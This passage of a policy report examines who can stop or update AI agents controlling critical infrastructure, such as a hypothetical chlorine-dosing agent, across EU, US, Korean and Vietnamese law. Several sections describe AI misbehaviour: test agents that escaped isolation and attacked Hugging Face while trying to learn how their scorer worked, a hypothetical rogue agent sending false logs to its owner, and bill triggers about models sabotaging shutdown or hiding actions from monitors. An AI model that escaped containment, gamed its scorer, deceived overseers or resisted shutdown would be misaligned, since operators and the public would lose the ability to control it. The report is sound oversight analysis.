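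Strict checks could also stop the right person from acting in time. A supervisor shouldn't have to find a password while chlorine levels are falling. The button in the control room can work without a password, because only staff can reach it and the worst result of pressing it needlessly should be a few hours on the simple controller. Public buttons are harder to protect from misuse. The British train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018.

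A restart needs stronger checks than a stop because a false restart could put a faulty agent back in control, while a false stop puts the plant on its fallback.

### How often does anyone stop harmful AI?

Perez also studied what happened when AI systems caused harm, starting with 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of them to develop the classification rules. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately classified the other 1,400, and Perez resolved their disagreements using rules set in advance. Perez excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

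In 972 of these cases, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers made the rest.

In 340 of the study's incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. The missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 of those cases, but for agentic systems it was usually technical. They accounted for 35 of the 632 cases, and 30 of these lacked a technical element. Of those 30, fifteen involved vehicles, eight robots and six software agents.

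The figures for agentic systems also suggest that people often don't use the stops they have, a problem that better technology wouldn't solve. Of the study's 120 incidents with such systems, 38 ended in a stop, and in 35 something needed for a stop was missing. In the other 47, a stop was available and nobody used it.

The study covers only reported incidents, so its 80 per cent figure is not the failure rate of AI stops in general. If someone quietly stops a system before it does any harm, the case is unlikely to reach the database. The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed about 80 per cent of the time on what had stopped a system, but only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the classification in five.

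The result for agentic systems needs particular caution because Perez had not registered that comparison in advance and the autonomy labels were among the least reliable. Moving five of the 30 technical cases to the other group would still leave 25 of 35 classed as technical, so the direction of the result is probably right for these incidents. But most of them involved vehicles and robots, so they are weak evidence about an LLM agent at a waterworks.

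### Staff who can take over

Even well-trained people with clear instructions often fail to stop when they should. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3 per cent of the time. A supervisor who has watched an agent choose good doses for months may be just as reluctant to interrupt it.

The supervisor also has to run the plant after stopping the agent. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish between systems that need a person's approval before they act and systems that act alone while a person watches and can intervene. Approving each dose would keep the supervisor in practice, but an agent that acts every five minutes would need her approval nearly 300 times a day. If she only watches, she gets almost no practice. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and too much information worsen people's judgement in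 a crisis, and they recommend investing substantially in simulations and exercises.

The utility could schedule its drills using the HSE's rule of thumb for testing protective systems, which is that the interval between tests should be about a tenth of the expected time between real uses. If the utility expects to stop the agent once a year, it would practise about every five weeks. With five shift teams, each would get about two drills a year, which doesn't seem excessive.

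Each drill should test everything from the button to the pumps. The HSE notes that the parts that do the physical work, such as valves and motors, are often the least reliable. A drill that ends when the screen shows that the agent has stopped won't reveal a sticking valve. Some drills should take place at night with the smallest crew, and some without a network connection or help from the integrator. A fault that affects every customer could overwhelm the integrator's support staff, as the blackout overwhelmed Waymo's.

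Short drills can't show whether staff could manage for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 withdrawal. The utility might run the plant without the agent for a full week each year. It would lose some efficiency that week but find out whether its fallback still works. It should do this before cutting the night shift to save money, because with nobody on site, the plant couldn't be run by hand.

### What the joint guidance asks of operators

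The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies covers many of these precautions. Besides keeping a fallback and control over disabling AI features, the agencies ask operators to:

- consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI, and ask vendors whether their product can run on site or without a constant internet connection;
- test the AI away from the live plant first;
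- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions;
- define safe operating limits, and thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems;
- log what the AI does under its own identity, distinct from those of staff and other machines;
- train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses;
- add ways to bypass or replace the AI to their safety procedures and incident plans.

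It matters that the agent has a separate identity. If it shares a login with the maintenance team, the utility can't revoke the agent's access without locking out the people needed to repair the plant.

The guidance suits AI that gives advice better than AI that controls equipment. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and gives the AI no permanent way back in. A system that advises staff can work this way because a person reads the advice and changes the dose. A hosted agent that sets the dose itself needs a route back to the pumps, which an attacker could also try to use. The agencies urge caution with such an agent because a problem can grow before staff notice it, but they don't forbid it.

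The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly concern office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards plants require. Because the guidance is voluntary, operators have to negotiate with their vendors for these protections. A large power company has engineers and lawyers who can do that, but a small water utility may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

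## What does AI law say about who may stop or change a system?

From December 2027, EU law will require a stop control even where an operator can't get one from its vendor by contract, at least for AI whose failure could endanger people. The United States has no general law on stopping AI systems, although Congress is considering a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. AI laws give operators less help with refusing or reversing an update. They deal with changes mostly by assigning responsibility for the system afterwards.

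### Which infrastructure AI the EU covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act, the integrator that builds the water utility's agent would normally be the "provider" and the utility the "deployer". The model vendor has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

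A chlorine-dosing agent is probably a safety component, although lawmakers narrowed the definition in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Bad dosing can make people ill, so the agent should qualify on that ground. An agent that only schedules pumps to save electricity is harder to classify. Its integrator would call that optimisation, but a bad schedule could lower the pressure enough to let dirty water into the pipes.

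The integrator makes this judgement first, much as a carmaker decides whether an update affects type approval, and both have an interest in the convenient answer. The integrator might argue that the law doesn't require a way to stop the agent because an independent dose limiter keeps the agent from endangering anyone. A regulator should probably reject that argument, because a dose within the limiter's range can still be too low.

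### From the stop button to the recall

| Article | Who acts | Duty or power | Applies to infrastructure AI from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider (the integrator) | Build in a way for a person to stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(5) | Deployer (the utility) | Suspend its own use if the system may be dangerous | 2 December 2027 |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | 2 December 2027 |
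| 79 and 82 | National authority | Require the responsible company to remove the risk; under Article 79, restrict or recall the system if it doesn't | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | European Commission | Require a model vendor to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

Article 14 requires a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The utility chooses the staff who may use it. As Perez points out, no public authority may press the button, and the Act doesn't define a safe state. The integrator therefore decides whether the button stops the pumps or hands them to the simple controller. It has to explain the oversight measures in its instructions for use, so a careful utility can find out what the button does before it buys.

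When the shift supervisor finds too little chlorine on Sunday morning, Article 26(5) applies to the utility. If the utility has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk, it must suspend the agent and inform the integrator and the national authority. It doesn't need anyone's permission to suspend the agent. This duty is the clearest support the Act gives an operator, and a contract that barred the utility from switching off the agent would presumably conflict with it.

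However, the utility still has to notice the danger. Perez objects that the utility follows the provider's instructions when monitoring the agent, and that the Act gives it no independent way to find faults. If the instructions only require staff to watch the agent's own display, staff could follow them and still miss the problem. The suspension covers only this plant. Other utilities with the same agent keep running it until they notice the fault themselves or someone with wider authority acts.

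Under Article 20, if the integrator considers that the agent breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately repair, disable, withdraw or recall the agent and tell the utilities. A repair is an update, and the Act does not require the integrator to get the utilities' consent for it. A utility that wants to test the repair first therefore needs that right in its contract.

The integrator must also report serious incidents to the authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. These deadlines are too long to rely on in an emergency, and Perez notes that nobody in the chain has to confirm that the system has stopped.

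A national authority can then give the responsible company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or recall the system itself. The Act's definition of a recall includes "taking out of service or disabling the use", so the power applies to agents already in use. If a system follows all the rules but is still dangerous, Article 82 allows the authority to require the company to remove the risk, which might well mean updating the system.

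If the Commission required a vendor to withdraw a model under Article 93, every European plant that used it could lose it at once, much as customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026. A vendor that refused could be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Which authority supervises the agent depends on who built it. If a model vendor builds the whole agent on its own model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the vendor, with some exceptions. If a separate integrator builds the agent, a national authority supervises the integrator and the Commission supervises only the model. In both cases the utility answers to the national authority. According to the European Union's amending regulation, a national authority that asks the AI Office to act on a system may wait up to four months to hear whether the Office will act.

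### The delay and the exemption for older systems

The duties to build in a way to stop a system and to suspend a dangerous one were due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. For critical infrastructure and some other uses, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, they apply from 2 August 2028, and machinery will follow its own sector's rules on AI. The Act's general start date stayed at 2 August 2026, according to a timeline from FPF (2026), a privacy think tank.

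Authorities therefore received their enforcement powers 16 months before infrastructure providers have to meet most of the requirements those powers cover. As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require anyone to give a European water utility a stop button.

Some agents will be exempt from the duties for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the requirements cover a system on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it later. The exemption applies to the whole design, so an integrator that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones without meeting the requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal waterworks, have to comply by August 2030 even if the systems are not modified.

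This exemption gives vendors a reason to leave old designs alone, because an integrator that replaces the agent's model with a safer one might lose it. LLM agents probably can't stay exempt for long, because vendors retire hosted models and force a change. A conventional system like K-water's, trained once on a plant's own data, could stay exempt for many years.

### When a change makes someone else the provider

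Under the AI Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in its original assessment and it affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's purpose.

Suppose the integrator sold the utility an agent for scheduling pumps, and both agreed that it was not high-risk. A year later, the treatment manager spends a minute giving the agent permission to set the chlorine dose. The utility has changed the agent's purpose and is now its provider. It has to supply the technical documentation, the assessment and the built-in stop, though it can't read much of the agent's code. This work could take many months.

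The integrator is then no longer the provider of that agent. Under the 2026 amendments, it must give documentation to the utility, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. But it has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Cautious integrators will probably include that restriction in every contract.

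Perez argues that these rules can shift the duty to act to a company less able to stop the system. For the waterworks, the problem is more likely to be repair, because the utility can stop the agent at the panel but can't correct a fault in code that another company wrote and still maintains.

The model vendor's replacement on Saturday night is harder to classify. If the integrator's assessment covered model changes and set tests for them, the replacement might not be a substantial modification. If it didn't, and the new model breaks the rules, the vendor made the modification and, on a literal reading, might become the provider of a waterworks controller it has never seen. Regulators seem more likely to hold the integrator responsible, because it chose a model name that switches to new versions automatically.

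The amended Act requires the integrator and the model vendor to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the integrator needs to comply. That agreement would be a sensible place for the vendor to promise version pinning and longer retirement notices. The Act doesn't list either, so a small integrator would have to persuade a much larger vendor to include them.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

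The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, deals with updates more directly. It covers most products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks, which should include the small computer linking the agent to the pumps. It doesn't cover cars, which have their own rules. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

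Manufacturers must deal with security holes throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They must supply security updates promptly and, except for some custom products, free of charge. Where technically feasible, they must also deliver security fixes separately from new features, an option car owners usually lack.

Where automatic updates are appropriate, the manufacturer must turn them on by default, give users an easy way to opt out, and let them postpone an update temporarily. The law's preamble exempts products whose users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. The vendor of a waterworks computer must therefore produce the fix but doesn't have to install it automatically, so the utility can choose when to install it.

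This division suits a plant better than the one in the vehicle rules, because the utility can get repairs without giving up control of their timing. One weakness is that a utility can keep postponing repairs and leave a known vulnerability open. The Act regulates manufacturers, so other laws have to deal with careless operators. Another weakness is that a manufacturer may stop repairing an old version if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without the cost of adapting their equipment. It isn't clear whether the weeks a utility spends testing a new version would count as such a cost.

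The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover the hosted model in the example. It covers remote processing that a product needs if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design, but the integrator only rents a general-purpose model from another company. Under a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, complying with the Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap. Neither law gives the utility a right to go back to the version of the model it used last week.

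### What American law provides

No U.S. federal law requires AI companies to be able to stop their systems or specifically authorizes an agency to order a stop. The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on export controls. A presidential order signed earlier that month set up voluntary government access to new models before release but expressly did not create a licensing requirement. In September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord recommending internal controls and outside audits. Perez found nothing in it about halting a system.

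California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced AI models to report dangerous incidents, including cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority. Neither law gives the authority that receives the report any power to interrupt the model.

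Among California's AI laws, the one on labelling AI-made content comes closest to requiring anyone to stop a system. If a customer alters a licensed image, video or audio generator so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the vendor must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering the change. None of these laws contains a similar duty for an agent that sets dangerous chlorine doses.

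Older laws fill part of this gap. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency can issue emergency orders when contamination threatens people's health and neither state nor local authorities have dealt with it. The agency could presumably order a utility to disconnect a faulty AI agent from its pumps. The agency wouldn't need the vendor's cooperation, because the utility controls the plant.

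### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill aimed at the largest AI companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product containing one.
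- It offers that system to others through a hosted service or a similar connection.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

In the water example, probably only the model vendor would qualify. The integrator earns too little, and the utility doesn't offer the model to anyone. K-water's conventional models would cost far too little to count. DHS, through CISA, would revise the definitions each year, so coverage could change.

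Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Being able to suspend one pattern of use is valuable for infrastructure because a vendor could block a model's use in cyberattacks without cutting off waterworks' access to it.

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder, graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. This last measure is both a stop and an update. However, a vendor can move a plant to a backup only if the plant has one, and the bill does not require operators to maintain one.

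The power to issue emergency orders depends on a "covered incident" outside structured testing. Four kinds of event qualify:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by disobeying instructions at critical infrastructure or changing safety limits without permission.

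An agent that raised its own dose ceiling would clearly fit the last description. One that tried to dose correctly but got it wrong probably wouldn't, unless the error killed ten people or did $100 million of damage. The bill mostly addresses AI that resists control, but the waterworks is more likely to suffer from an agent's mistake.

DHS must also determine that an incident "has occurred" before it issues an order, so the emergency power alone would not let it act on a warning. The graduated measures apply when there is credible evidence of a risk, but DHS would first need to write them into its rules.

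The bill gives infrastructure only weak protection from the harm a shutdown can cause. DHS must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown capability, but the section on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement. That section requires only that action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. DHS could consider the risk to infrastructure such as waterworks when it issues an order, but the text doesn't clearly require it to.

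After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance. The company doesn't have to warn users before the model stops, so a utility might first learn of the order when its agent stops working.

The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. DHS then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours might not have an answer until a week after the order. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill gives these rights only to the company, so a utility that had lost its agent could not use them, even if it had evidence that the shutdown was doing more harm than the incident.

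Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency section up to $20 million. At the higher rate, a company at the revenue threshold would owe a year's qualifying revenue in 25 days. The largest AI companies could keep paying for much longer, though the government could also take them to court. The bill doesn't say when a shutdown ends or what evidence would justify a restart.

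### The breach at Hugging Face

The bill's sponsors linked the bill to an attack that OpenAI had disclosed two days before they introduced it. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computers, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Independent investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

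Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI had by far the greatest capacity to stop the agents, but Hugging Face acted first because it could see what they were doing. A utility could well be in the same position if an outside agent attacked its plant, so it should be able to cut its own connections without waiting for anyone to identify the vendor.

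The bill might not have applied to this case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing, where the breach began. The article also notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, but the agent combined an existing GPT model with one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers, but the bill's text doesn't settle whether it did.

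The sponsors also cite the June order against Anthropic. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a remedy for the problems behind both cases. But the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards doesn't clearly match any of the bill's four triggers, since people caused it and the reported model behaviour involved neither resistance nor mass harm. The bill text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why it fits the breach poorly.

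In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, or he will have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no new text has followed.

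### SB 1047 and Montana's Right to Compute Act

California's legislature passed a broader shutdown requirement, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to promptly stop a model's training and shut down the model and every derivative under their control. Developers would have had to specify in advance when they would use this capability and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies running large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too.

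SB 1047 directed its infrastructure warning to the company carrying out the shutdown, which is more useful than directing it to officials writing rules, as the Kill Switch bill does. But a developer often doesn't know which of its customers run waterworks, or whether they have a fallback. SB 1047 also let the developer decide whether to stop a system. Perez calls the Kill Switch bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

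Montana instead regulates the organisation that uses the AI. Its 2025 Right to Compute Act requires only that operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure develop a risk management policy after deploying the AI, taking into account recognised frameworks such as NIST's. A plan that the operator has prepared under federal requirements is enough. People often describe the Act as requiring a shutdown switch, but that requirement comes from an earlier version of the bill, which would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time.

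A good policy would include a way to stop the system and a fallback, but a Montana utility could apparently comply with the act without building either. The act also lets the state restrict lawful private use of computing only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An order addressing a danger to drinking water would probably pass that test, but a company could use the test to contest a precautionary order. Montana was right to regulate the operator, which runs the plant, but it dropped the duty that would have mattered most in an emergency.

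### Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has one of the most direct legal powers to stop a system. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown when people's lives or bodies are in imminent danger. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency could send the request to K-water, which runs the plant, without going through any AI company.

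But Korea only recommends that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could ask K-water for an emergency shutdown and find that the function doesn't exist. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no organisation dedicated to it, would work in a real emergency. Two agencies could make conflicting requests, or each could leave the matter to the other. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

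Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The organisation using the system must record and report the incident and help with the repair. State agencies can order a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authority can also act on a risk of serious harm before an incident occurs.

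On paper, the Vietnamese law therefore lets officials act faster than the EU's does. It also gives them more freedom to stop a system that a plant depends on, and the provisions Perez reproduces don't require them to check whether the plant has a fallback.

### Seven of forty

Perez looked for stop requirements in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding ones in only seven. These come from the EU, China, South Korea, Vietnam and California (its labelling law). Only the EU's AI Act, South Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's AI law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service, blocking content or ending a licence. No instrument covers the server that runs an agent's program, the chips or the power supply.

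The proportion depends on what Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and another eleven are voluntary documents, which could not contain a binding requirement. Counting the chatbot laws as one and leaving out the voluntary documents gives seven of about 17, which is still a minority but a larger share than in the full set of forty.

The survey also excludes laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate older activities in which people now use AI. That makes sense for a study of AI law, but it leaves out some of the strongest powers to stop a system. Texas, for example, requires its motor vehicle department to suspend, revoke or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle isn't safe to operate. The figure therefore doesn't mean that regulators are powerless over AI in infrastructure. A water or transport regulator may already be able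 to stop an activity, whatever software it uses.

### Could the government cut the power?

If every other method of stopping an AI system failed, officials might try to cut the electricity to the computers running it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly and lawfully.

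In one hypothetical case, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and sends its owner false logs. The model's developer can't stop it, because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Cancelling the agent's credentials doesn't work either, because nobody has a complete list of the accounts it has created.

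The next step would be to ask the data centre to shut down the equipment. If it refused, the government could seek a court order. The researchers consider this the most realistic route, but it takes time. Disconnecting the site from the internet would mean reaching every network company that serves it, under laws untested for this purpose. Cutting the grid connection might not stop the equipment at first, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power.

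Finding the right building could also be hard. Running a model takes much less computing than training it, so an agent could be running at any of many sites that are smaller and less visible than the few that train the largest models. Colgan and colleagues also accept that cutting power is unlikely to help if the agent can move elsewhere faster than officials can find it. They argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The Kill Switch bill has this weakness because its orders go to AI companies, and the developer in this scenario no longer controls the agent.

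A power cut could also stop agents that nobody meant to stop, such as a model in the same building that a waterworks relies on for its chlorine dose.

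## Who should hold which power?

The operator should decide what software runs at its own plant and when to stop it. The vendor should have to supply repairs, and the regulator should be able to forbid a whole fleet to run without those repairs. Aviation works roughly like this, and most of the arrangement would suit a waterworks. But there are serious arguments for giving the vendor or the regulator more power, and for requiring all three to agree.

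### The case for the vendor

An integrator that serves many plants can detect and correct rare mistakes faster than any single operator can. Suppose the agent makes a particular dangerous mistake once every ten years at each plant. A utility's staff might see it once or twice in their careers and blame a sticking valve. An integrator that serves 2,000 plants would see it about four times a week, could recognise the pattern within days, and could then correct the problem at every plant.

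Williams and colleagues think regulators are right to start with the companies that build the underlying models, because these usually have the resources to act effectively. The firms that adapt the models are so numerous and varied that one set of rules is unlikely to suit them all. Small utilities are even less likely to have those resources or to fit a single set of rules.

The vendor acts without knowing the condition of each plant. A new version may help 1,999 utilities and fail at the one whose river is in flood. Operators should therefore choose when a repair is installed at their plant, but they should have a deadline, because some would certainly leave known security holes open without one. Since the vendor has a wider view of faults, it should be required to report them and supply repairs quickly.

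### The case for the operator

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that emergency shutdown systems are already standard at refineries and chemical plants. These systems act on conditions at the site. The water utility can do so too, because its shift supervisor can test the water and knows that the standby pump is in pieces. The utility also has to supply the town the next morning, so it suffers directly if a bad agent is left running or a good one is stopped.

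Many operators, however, know very little about AI. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people. Perez argues that organisations using AI depend more on its provider than earlier operators depended on manufacturers, because they can't inspect the model. Operators may also have the wrong incentives. A utility that has cut its night shift to save money has a strong reason to keep an agent running even when there are doubts about it.

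Stopping an agent takes much less expertise than judging an update, though. The supervisor doesn't need to know why the chlorine is low to take the agent off the pumps. For updates, Perez would give operators in the EU the provider's testing records, which now go only to authorities that ask for them. Operators would also report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas the AI Act has them inform the provider first. If an operator presented credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

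### The case for the regulator

A vendor and a utility can agree on something that suits them both and endangers other people. For example, a new version might save money on chemicals but slightly raise the risk of an outbreak, and the residents most likely to fall ill are not party to the contract. A regulator can weigh those residents' interests, compare utilities, and compel reluctant ones to act.

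Its mistakes can be correspondingly large. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out its human controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers. An official's order to those controllers would achieve little. Attackers would also try very hard to forge a message that could halt 2,000 waterworks.

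*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument about the June order against Anthropic. He argues that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

These are good reasons to limit a regulator's power but weaker reasons to deny it any. An order can include a reason and an end date. It can also specify a result and leave operators to achieve it, which removes the need for a central switch.

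### The case for joint control

The strictest form of joint control requires everyone to agree before anything happens. This protects against one party's bad decision, just as requiring signatures from several parties protects an update channel, but it is a poor way to decide on a shutdown because any one party can block it.

Suppose the vendor, the utility and the regulator each independently overlook one real emergency in five. The agent will keep running in only 0.8 per cent of real emergencies if any one of them may stop it, but in 49 per cent if all three have to agree.

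Letting any party stop the agent causes more needless stops. If each party raises two false alarms a year, the plant will run on the simple controller for six short periods, which is tolerable if the controller works. Restarting the agent needs more caution than stopping it, so it makes sense to require more than one party's agreement. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because if the utility and the regulator both rely on the vendor's data, they will tend to overlook the same dangers.

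People usually complain that under joint control, everybody waits for somebody else to act. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Containing it took antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names, all working voluntarily. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

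As Perez notes, a single authority in charge of everything would still need a way to contact every company involved, a plan for the order of their actions, and a way to check that each had acted. It is probably better to assign each decision to one party and give the others a veto only where delay is fairly safe.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched nose-down without a command and briefly lost some height while the autopilot stayed on. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation can corrupt data that the flight controls need. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, said a software update had introduced the weakness. In the worst case, the fault could have moved the aircraft's elevators, which control its pitch, far enough to overload the structure.

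On 28 November Airbus asked airlines to act, and the same day EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued binding orders that required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which has since replaced the emergency order, keeps that deadline and its one exception, which allows up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers can do the work.

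Engineers repaired most of the jets by restoring the previous software. Daily Sabah's *Majority of recalled A320 jets received required update* reports that they uploaded it by cable from a device called a data loader. Delta and Wizz Air had finished by Saturday 29 November with no effect on their operations, according to The Jakarta Post's *Global airlines race to fix jets as Airbus apologizes following A320 recall* (2025). On Monday, Airbus (2025) said that fewer than 100 of the about 6,000 aircraft it had thought might be affected were still waiting for the repair.

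Those remaining jets were less than 2 per cent of the total. Tesla took two years to get that close to completing its Autopilot recall, even though it could send the repair over the air. The comparison slightly overstates the airlines' speed, because some of the 6,000 jets turned out not to need the change. Even so, professional operators working to a firm deadline with a slow installation method were much faster than car owners who had a quick method and could choose when to use it.

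The orders left airlines some discretion. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 American aircraft and estimated that about 550 might need the work, at three hours of labour each. Airlines had to follow the steps marked as required in the instructions, but they could adapt the others under their own maintenance programmes or ask the FAA to approve a different method. Airbus needed the airlines' cooperation to install the software, though airlines could not carry passengers in a jet that still needed the repair.

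The weekend also exposed weaknesses. Airbus's first alert did not list serial numbers, so airlines struggled to work out which jets it covered. Because of reporting delays, Airbus did not know exactly which software each aircraft was running. Aaj TV's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* reports that at least one major airline fell behind because it had too few data loaders, and that some older jets needed new computers.

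A water utility's situation differs from an airline's in three ways. An aircraft is safe on the ground, but a town still needs water while its utility tests a repair. The airlines could go back to software with a long service record, whereas the vendor of a hosted model may already have withdrawn the old version. Perez also points out that airlines have their own engineering departments and flight-data monitoring, backed by independent accident investigators. Few water utilities have anything comparable for AI.

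### Instructions on the power grid

Grid operators are a closer match for the water utility because they have to keep the service running while they follow orders. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Under its standard IRO-001, a reliability coordinator, which monitors the grid across a wide area, can issue operating instructions to the companies that run power stations and lines. A company must comply unless it physically can't or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it can't comply, it has to tell the coordinator.

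Another standard, COM-002, is meant to prevent misunderstandings. When a coordinator gives one person a spoken instruction, that person repeats it back and the coordinator confirms it. A similar procedure would help the water utility's supervisor know whether her stop button worked.

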